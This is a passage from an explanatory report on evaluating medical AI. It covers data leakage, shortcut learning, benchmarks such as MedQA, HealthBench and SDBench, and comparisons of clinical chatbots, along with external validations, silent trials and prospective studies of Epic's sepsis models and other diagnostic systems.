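The choice of cases also affects how well doctors seem to perform by comparison. The 21 generalists in the 2025 study, who had a median of 12 years' experience, diagnosed 20% of the cases correctly. This does not mean that they misdiagnose 80% of their own patients.

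Case selection can also make a test set too easy. If the sick patients all have advanced disease and the rest are healthy volunteers, the test set leaves out the borderline patients who are hardest for doctors to diagnose, and both sensitivity and specificity will look better than they would in a clinic.

### Leakage

The first Epic sepsis model got part of the answer from doctors' orders in the record. Diagnosis codes can cause more extreme leakage. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* criticises researchers who use the codes from a hospital stay to predict the outcome of the same stay, even though staff finalise the codes only after discharge. One code is for brain death, so a model given that code can easily predict that the patient will die in hospital. The documentation for MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two widely used collections of hospital records, warns against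 using the codes this way.

Leakage can greatly inflate a model's score. *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation* reports an experiment with five models of ovarian cancer risk. When the models could use every numerical column in the data, four reached an AUROC of at least 0.9999. Such a score is implausible for a disease with varied biomarkers, and it suggested that some columns recorded administrative steps or events after the diagnosis. Under a protocol designed to exclude leakage, the AUROC was about 0.70. The protocol also restricted the models to a panel of biomarkers, so some of the fall may come from losing legitimate information.

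Another kind of leakage occurs when the same patients are in both the training and test data. If a woman has had six X-rays and four of them are in the training data, a model may recognise her ribs or her pacemaker in the other two and predict the label it learned from the first four. Splitting the data by patient, rather than by image or recording, prevents this. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes and found that almost half had split by recording. Their own experiments showed that this often greatly exaggerates accuracy.

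### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but is not a sign of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A network could identify an X-ray's source more than 99.9% of the time, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one would give an AUROC of 0.86 without any examination of the lungs.

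A network trained on X-rays from both places had an AUROC of 0.93 on other X-rays from those places, but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University. To test whether the difference in pneumonia prevalence explained the drop, the researchers built new training sets in which they controlled it. When pneumonia was equally common at both sites, the network did about as well on the Indiana X-rays as on its own test set. When pneumonia was ten times more common at one site, the network's score rose on its own test set but not on the Indiana X-rays.

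A random held-out set cannot reveal this fault, because it contains the same markers and the same difference in prevalence as the training data. Newer imaging models learn from much larger and more varied datasets, but Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* that these models still often classify disease significantly less accurately on data from other sources.

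### Averages that hide a failing group

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*, examined a model that detects pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung that can make it collapse. Pneumothorax is often treated with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 for pneumothorax without one. The model therefore performed worse on the patients who could benefit most from it, since patients with a drain have already been diagnosed.

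To find this, someone had to go back to the images and record which patients had drains. The overall figure did not show it, and the usual breakdown by age and sex would not have either.

A model can fail badly on a small group of patients with little effect on its average performance. If it finds 95% of 900 cases in one group and 50% of 100 cases in another, its overall sensitivity is 90.5%. Investigators who check smaller groups separately often have too few cases to measure sensitivity precisely. With 20 cases and an observed sensitivity of 50%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

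### Exam questions and graded conversations

A conventional model gives one kind of output, such as a risk score, which investigators can check against a label. Language models answer in free text on almost any medical subject, so developers have had to devise other tests.

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph, including the relevant test results, and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. Marking is simple because each question has one correct option. But the best models now get nearly everything right, which makes them hard to compare, and the questions are public, so a model may have been trained on them. MedQA also doesn't test whether a model can work out which facts matter, a large part of a doctor's work, because the question writer has already selected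 them.

HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found language models accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. Doctors need that list early, before they know which tests to order. Ordinary hospital paperwork also seems to be harder for the models than exams. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, a benchmark that tested 95 language models on 87 tasks based on real clinical data in nine languages. Even the strongest models were unreliable on tasks resembling everyday clinical documentation.

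HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, instead tests models on 5,000 conversations, some with patients and some with health workers. The model writes the next reply in each conversation. Physicians wrote a rubric for each one, with points for what a good reply should contain and deductions for what it should not. In a hypothetical conversation with a man who has chest pain, a reply might earn 10 points for advising him to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain began, and lose 8 for suggesting that he wait until morning. A reply that advised him to call an ambulance but didn't ask when the pain began would score 10 out of 15, or 67%.

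This is closer to how people use chatbots than an exam is, and a rubric can penalise dangerous advice. But the rubric also fixes in advance what a good answer contains, so an unexpected but better answer may earn no points. An AI model usually does the marking, so the score also depends on that model's judgement.

### Simulated diagnosis

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that most medical AI models receive the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and scans all at once. Microsoft's benchmark, SDBench, requires the model to request this information. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient, for example that a 29-year-old woman was admitted with a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil. The model or physician can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a final diagnosis.

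A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only the findings that the player requests. At first it replied "Not Available" when the published case did not mention a test, which hinted that the test was irrelevant, so Nori and colleagues had it generate a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The benchmark also adds up the cost, at $300 for each visit plus the price of every test.

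Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth objects to poor-value tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. In one case from the 2025 study, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. An exam question could hardly test whether a model would ask about hand sanitiser, because the question would have to mention it.

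On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published newer results in *Science* and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The benchmark now also included a set of more typical emergency department cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex journal cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
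| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The emergency cases partly answer the complaint about case selection, because the system's lead fell from 47 percentage points to 33 but was still large. In another study in *Science*, OpenAI's older o1 model also outperformed physicians on a range of reasoning tasks, including real emergency department cases, according to the summary in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

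Memorisation is unlikely to explain Microsoft's result. In the 2025 study, the researchers kept the 56 most recent cases hidden until they had settled on a method. The journal had published most of those cases after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest.

The design therefore provides good evidence that the system can choose useful questions and tests and reach the right diagnosis from the results, but weaker evidence that it diagnoses better than doctors in practice. Access to references raised the physicians' score on the complex cases by 14 points, and the study did not test what specialists or a hospital team would have added. Of the 21 physicians in the 2025 study, 17 worked in primary care, where they would normally refer such patients.

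The simulated patient is also easier to question than a real one. The gatekeeper answers every clear question accurately and in clinical language, whereas real patients forget or omit details and describe symptoms vaguely. Lay people who consult a chatbot can do worse than the chatbot does alone. No one in the simulation receives treatment, waits for a result or suffers from a biopsy. Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston talk to MAI-DxO, and to compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

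### Two comparisons with opposite results

At work, doctors already use both general language models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and specialised tools built for clinicians, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer medical questions with references. In June 2026, two studies compared the two types and came to opposite conclusions.

A team from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, including the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann, published the first in *Nature Medicine*. It began with 500 questions from MedQA and 500 items from HealthBench, and TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* lists the results:

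| Tool | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Claude and OpenEvidence differ by three questions out of 500 on MedQA, which is far too few to show that either is better. The gaps on HealthBench are much wider. But Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that peer reviewers objected that the answers to both benchmarks might have been in the general models' training data. In response, the researchers added 100 real questions that physicians had put to a language model. Three physicians from a group of 12 marked each answer without knowing which tool had produced it. The general models again scored higher than the specialised tools, which did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google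 search.

In the second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence and asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three general models. Their main measure was the win difference, the share of comparisons a tool won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21. OpenEvidence also came first for clinical utility, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

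| | NYU Langone study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the real questions came from | A ChatGPT service for an organisation's staff | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Graders | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 states, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method | Each answer marked alone against a rubric | Two answers compared side by side |
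| What they graded | Correctness, clarity, completeness, safety | Accuracy, clinical utility, sources, ease of checking, completeness |
| Higher-rated type | General models | Specialised tool |

The studies probably disagree partly because each took its questions from users of the type of tool that won. Doctors ask the two types different things. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston teaching hospital's research centre, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. A product tuned to its own users' questions should do well on a sample of them.

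That cannot be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also included 187 questions from HealthBench. Physicians who compared the answers to those questions still preferred OpenEvidence, by 14 points for accuracy. In the NYU study, where a panel of three AI models graded the answers, OpenEvidence scored well below every general model on the same benchmark. The grading method therefore probably matters too, although the two studies also tested different versions of some models.

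The criteria may also have skewed the results. Marks for clarity favour general models, which write more fluently, as Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT pointed out to Spichak. Marks for sources favour a tool designed around references. Graders also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, so it may have come last partly because its answers were short. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, so length does not explain its lead over those two.

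Both studies have drawn suspicion. OpenEvidence says the NYU researchers asked for access to its software so they could build a competing product, and published only after it refused. Oermann says the team disclosed its interests properly and stands by the results. In the second study, OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the academic authors agreed on the plan and analyzed the results without knowing which tool was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts, but those without accounts also preferred its answers, by a smaller margin. Graders often disagreed, most of all about which answer was easier to check.

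A fair test would use both grading methods on answers to both sets of real questions. Feng and colleagues have released their questions, answers and ratings, but the NYU team has published only a sample of its questions. Until someone runs that test, a hospital choosing between the two types would learn more by having its own specialists compare answers to its own doctors' questions.

Neither study followed any patients. Ghassemi thinks there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves outcomes. Rodman replies that they are reference works, and that nobody expects a reference work to necessarily affect outcomes. If the systems are only meant to give doctors correct and usable answers, grading their answers to real questions comes fairly close to testing that. However, the graders were not treating the patients the questions were about, and they spent a median of about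 two minutes on each comparison.

### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still worth using despite these faults, partly because they are fast and cheap. In the 2025 Microsoft study, physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each of 764 diagnoses, or about 150 hours. Running the AI cost about 15 cents a case, or less than $50 for all 304 cases. Developers release new models every few months, too often for any hospital to run a trial of each.

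Benchmarks are also repeatable. In the 2025 study, fifteen off-the-shelf models could attempt the same journal cases with the same gatekeeper and prices, whereas no two real patients are alike. Benchmarks can include rare conditions that a single hospital might not see for years. Missing a fatal disease in a benchmark harms no patient, so developers can test a model on the cases where a mistake would be most dangerous.

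Investigators can avoid many of these faults by splitting data by patient, removing information recorded after the prediction, including healthy people and reporting results for the groups that matter to treatment. The study that showed the first Epic sepsis model's warnings came late was itself retrospective, and it needed only stored scores and the times of doctors' orders.

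## Tests on new patients without affecting their care

A model that does well on stored cases from its developer's own hospital may fail on other patients. Investigators can check this without changing anyone's treatment by using external validation, a silent trial or a prospective accuracy study. In a prospective accuracy study, they enrol patients as they arrive and give all of them the reference standard, whatever the model's output. Researchers have used the first two designs on Epic's sepsis model, and their results vary widely with the choices they made.

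### Another hospital's records

In an external validation, investigators choose patients who fit the model's intended use, give the model only the data that existed at the time of prediction, and compare its output with what happened to the patients. If they adjust the model to fit these patients, they need to test the adjusted model on a new group.

Testing on patients from a later year at the same hospital shows whether the model stays accurate when treatment and record keeping change. Testing on patients from a different hospital also shows whether it relies on local practices, such as the X-ray markers that the pneumonia networks used.

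Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on data from three sites. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

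At an alert threshold of six, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 sepsis cases. Most of the cases it caught hardly needed an alert, because clinicians had given timely antibiotics. Only 183 of the flagged patients, about one in 38 flagged stays, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. An alert was most likely to help these patients.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic had counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and billing habits differ between hospitals. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way predicts when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and they sometimes miss it. Singh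 did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled external validations of several Epic models.

| Epic model | Epic's own AUROC | Pooled AUROC from external validations |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
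| Clinical deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Performance often falls on new patients, but not always, since the deterioration model's barely dropped. The pooled AUROC for sepsis comes from three studies at 11 sites and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. It is little use to an individual hospital because the AUROC at single sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The lowest and highest values came from the same network of nine hospitals, so even a result from another hospital in the network would have been a poor guide.

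### Running a model in silence

Archived records are more complete and accurate than live ones, because by the time a researcher downloads them, staff have filled in late entries and the laboratory has corrected its mistakes. A model running on a ward has to work with whatever is in the record at that minute.

For a silent trial, the hospital connects the model to its live records and stores each prediction with the time, hidden from clinicians. Once the outcomes are known, the investigators compare them with the predictions. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, points out that they test more than accuracy. They also show whether the system keeps running, whether the data it needs are available, and whether its output arrives in time for someone to act on it.

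Hiding the output in a silent trial also prevents the model from influencing the labels that investigators use to judge it. A visible sepsis alert may prompt clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the usual definition of sepsis.

*The silent trial*, a 2022 paper, describes a trial that revealed a model's failure before surgeons could rely on it. The model predicted which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, had an obstruction. Its AUROC had been 0.90 in earlier testing but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The team looked for causes and found that the infants' ages had shifted, the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, and the images came in a different format. After the team corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two independent silent datasets. The researchers also found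 that patients did not understand how the model would be used in their care, and designed its interface with this in mind.

Researchers have no agreed way to run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that qualified. These articles differed widely in what they called the trials, how they described them and why they ran them, and the reviewers found no formal guidelines. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that the trials also varied greatly in how they were run and what they measured. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate review, also concludes that the practice is not yet standardised.

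A company that advertises a silent trial could therefore mean a few days of checking the data feed or several months of measuring accuracy. A buyer would want to know how long the trial ran, whether anyone changed the model during that time, and how the investigators determined which patients had the condition.

The labels "prospective" and "retrospective" are less informative here than knowing when the model made its predictions and whether clinicians saw them. Patel and colleagues class the Michigan studies of the first Epic model as prospective, although the studies' own abstracts call them retrospective. Both labels are defensible when a hospital computes scores live and researchers analyse them later.

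### The second version at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Each hospital can refit the new version to its own patients before switching it on.

The largest test of version 2 is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had refitted the model. Version 2's alerts were live, while version 1 kept running silently in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The AUROC ranged across sites from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 and from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. Version 2 was better at every site and every threshold.

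To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV, per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case that begins within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
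| Median warning before sepsis begins | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The same score means different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

The model did best at the two systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department. The researchers think it detects infections patients arrive with more easily than the often more complicated ones that develop in hospital. If so, it is weakest on the wards, where early warning may be most useful.

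The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour but had no blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis encounters, with the highest share at Michigan. If they count as missed, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

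### Three definitions of sepsis

Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States, ran version 2 silently at its nine hospitals from March to August 2024 before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* compares the model's scores from 198,494 encounters against three established definitions of sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, the government uses SEP-1 to judge hospitals' quality of care, and public health agencies use the Adult Sepsis Event to track how common sepsis is.

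| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Someone promoting the model could accurately quote the 0.94, and a critic could just as accurately quote the PPV of 5.9%. The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, so Sepsis-3 is the fairest test of whether it learned its task. But SEP-1 is more relevant to a hospital that mainly wants to improve its official quality scores.

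The choice of patients mattered as much as the definition of sepsis. About 68% of the encounters were emergency department visits after which the patient went home, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.75. Low scores for people who were never very ill therefore did a lot to raise the overall AUROC, which was 0.89. Doctors need more help with the patients they admit, because it is harder to tell which of them have sepsis.

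The study also included a decision curve, in which version 2 had a positive net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, where false alarms do little harm. No cut-off gave a PPV above 50%. The model might reasonably prompt a nurse to check on a patient, but its score alone would be a poor reason to start antibiotics.

### One verdict per patient or one per score

Version 2 produces a score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays four days receives 384. Most studies use only each patient's highest score before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay if it never did, and test whether patients with sepsis scored higher. Studies can instead treat each score as a separate forecast and check whether sepsis began within the next few hours.

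Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both with the same data. Version 2 of the model was running silently at three hospitals in the Boston area, and the researchers analysed 31,951 stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis. They counted a score of 25 or more as an alert.

| | One verdict per patient | Repeated forecasts |
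|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

Suppose a patient sets off an alert on Monday, recovers, sets off another on Wednesday afternoon and develops sepsis that evening. The per-patient method records one success and leaves out Monday's alert. Scoring each forecast separately counts Monday's alert as a false alarm, which is how it would have seemed to the doctor who answered it.

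The per-patient method also uses scores from different periods for the two groups. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who had it, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. The median stay was 6.8 days for patients with sepsis and 4.7 hours for those without, so many patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues argue that an AUROC calculated this way does not correspond to any coherent clinical decision.

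The difference was smaller at other hospitals. In the study of four health systems, the AUROC for sepsis within 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85 when every score was counted, and at Mass General Brigham it was 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. The Boston-area hospitals used Epic's general version without refitting it, which may explain part of their lower figure. The way accuracy was calculated may explain more. Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results, which removes an advantage that a pooled analysis can give a model. Sepsis and high scores are both most common soon after arrival, so a model can appear more accurate in a pooled analysis merely because it scores new arrivals higher.

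The right method depends on what the hospital does with an alert. If the first alert puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, it is reasonable to judge the model once per patient. Over a whole stay, the four health systems had to evaluate between four and eight alerts for each case. If every alert interrupts a doctor who must decide whether to act now, 21 to 35 alerts per case within 12 hours is closer to what doctors would experience. That figure still overstates the interruptions at most hospitals, because a patient whose score stays high for three hours adds a dozen scores above the threshold, and most hospitals would not show them all.

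Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours. In the study of four health systems, a simulated eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. In the Boston-area data, an eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off false alarms first, and the mute that follows can also silence the later, correct alert.

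Even one alert per patient can give staff too much to check. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold score of nine best balanced sensitivity and specificity, catching 82% of Sepsis-3 cases and flagging 21% of all encounters. Across the nine hospitals, it would flag about 250 patients a day, of whom about 29 had sepsis. Whether this workload is tolerable depends on how long each check takes and who does it, which a silent trial cannot measure.

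### Warnings before anyone suspects sepsis

Evaluators must also choose whether to count warnings that arrive after clinicians have begun to act. In the study by Kamran and colleagues, leaving out these warnings lowered version 1's AUROC to 0.47.

| Scores included | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 38% | 8% |
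| Also before any order that suggests suspicion | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of those stays, so a PPV of 5% is about what the hospital would get by picking patients at random. The AUROC was 0.62 for all scores before the criteria were met. It fell to 0.53 when only scores before the first blood culture order were counted, but was still 0.61 when the cutoff was the first order for fluids. Doctors give fluids for many reasons, but they usually order a blood culture because they suspect an infection.

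In response to the result, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organisations had used the same model with different workflows and reported better patient outcomes. An accuracy study cannot refute that claim. But if the model rarely alerts staff to anything they don't already suspect, any improvement probably comes from the new workflow, such as having a nurse make sure that treatment starts on time.

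Version 2 does much better on this test. At Michigan, its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.80 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The comparison with version 1 is not exact, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the later one did not treat fluids as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. But fluids made little difference to version 1's results, so leaving them out is unlikely to explain the improvement.

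A warning that comes before the official starting time Sepsis-3 assigns to a case may still be too late, because doctors may want to treat the patient well before then. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the official start. Version 2's median warning came 1.9 hours before the official start at Emory and 4.2 hours before it at MetroHealth, which is late by that standard at both sites.

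The clinicians in the survey had time to think and may have guessed that the cases involved sepsis, so they were probably quicker to treat than they would be on a busy ward. The time between a warning and clinicians' actual orders is therefore a better measure of the warning's value than the time between the warning and the official start. Version 2 had a positive lead over actual orders at all four health systems.

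### When every participant gets the reference standard

All these sepsis studies took their labels from ordinary care, so they could miss cases that nobody suspected, as in Houston. Including more patients would not solve this problem, because nobody collected the missing information.

Screening for eye disease shows how large the error can be. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes have their eyes photographed, and 100 of them have retinopathy (damage to the retina). A program flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 people without retinopathy, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Now suppose eye specialists examine everyone the program flags but only one in ten of the others, and make no mistakes. They find the 80 cases it flagged and only two of the 20 it missed, so sensitivity appears to be 80/82, or 98%. Of the 171 people they examine who don't have retinopathy, the program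 flagged 90 and correctly passed 81, so specificity appears to be 81/171, or 47%.

A prospective accuracy study avoids this by examining everyone. The best-known example in medical AI is the 2018 study of IDx-DR by Michael Abràmoff and colleagues. IDx-DR reads photographs of the retina and decides whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. The researchers recruited people at American primary care clinics, whose own staff took the photographs. An independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same participants without seeing the program's answers. The program met the researchers' preset targets for sensitivity and specificity, and in April 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first AI system to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the images.

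The study matched the program's intended use closely, with ordinary clinics and staff and patients who did not already have a diagnosis of retinopathy. It measured the program's accuracy but not whether patients then went to the specialist or kept their sight. Later studies have added to the evidence. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists a randomised trial, external validation in several countries and post-market evidence for the program, now called LumineticsCore in the United States. Some competitors have far less evidence. For OphtAI, the review found only retrospective evidence and no external validation.

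Pathology suits this kind of study because a pathologist examines every specimen anyway. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,357 consecutive patients enrolled at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou between October 2024 and November 2025. Enrolling consecutive patients prevents researchers from choosing the clearest cases. The study's model, PulmoFoundation, performed 11 tasks on images of lung tissue, such as telling benign from malignant growths, with an average AUROC of 0.923.

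An average over 11 tasks can hide a weak result on one of them. In the team's earlier retrospective tests on biopsies, the AUROC was 1.000 for distinguishing lung cancers from cancers that had spread from elsewhere, but 0.877 for sorting cancers into four types. Nanfang had also supplied patients for those earlier tests, so the new cohort tested the model in a later period but not at a new hospital. The choice of hospital may matter, since the model's AUROC for telling benign from malignant biopsies was 0.970 at Nanfang and 0.916 at another hospital.

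Guo and colleagues also estimated how much work the model could save if pathologists relied on it when it was most confident. At thresholds fixed in advance, it could have reduced second reviews for 69% of biopsies, with a PPV of 1.000. For frozen sections, which pathologists read while the patient is still on the operating table, the figures were 83% and 0.991. About nine in every 1,000 of those confident calls would be wrong, while the surgeon is deciding how much lung to remove. The savings are hypothetical because they depend on pathologists trusting the model enough to skip the second review.

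### Why no validation is final

Results for the Epic models differ by hospital, definition and method, and results for other models are no more stable. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that we should expect this variation, for three reasons.

Patients differ from place to place, which can change how well a model predicts. One model predicted deaths among people in hospital with COVID-19. When researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, there were on average 0.65 deaths for every one it predicted, but the ratio varied so much that a new hospital could expect anything from 0.23 to 1.89. A model's AUROC can fall even if the model learned nothing false, because patients who are more alike are harder to rank. When researchers tested 104 models of cardiovascular disease on new data, the median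 AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and about a third of the loss arose for this reason.

Clinicians also differ in how they measure the same thing. In a study of ovarian tumours, 40 clinicians recorded whether their patients used hormonal therapy. Some recorded it for almost none of their patients and others for about 20%, partly because some asked more thoroughly and partly because they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model that uses this information will give different predictions for the same woman depending on who examines her. If a model learned from careless measurements, more careful ones can make it less accurate.

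Patients and medicine also change over time. EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, yet its AUROC did not steadily decline. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would not have noticed that the predicted risk had risen to almost three times the actual death rate.

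Van Calster and colleagues conclude that an external validation shows only how a model performed in one setting at one time. They criticise researchers who declare a model "validated" because its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, since those cut-offs have no scientific basis. They also question journals that require an external validation in every paper about a new model, because developers may respond by reporting only the one hospital where the model did well. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* similarly says that people wrongly take "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use.

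Evidence from other hospitals is still useful. If a model has performed well at dozens of varied hospitals, with little difference in results between them, the next hospital can be fairly confident, though not certain, that it will work there too. The first Epic sepsis model gave no basis for such confidence, because its results were poor and varied between hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues therefore want studies to include many sites and report how much performance varies between them, as well as the average.

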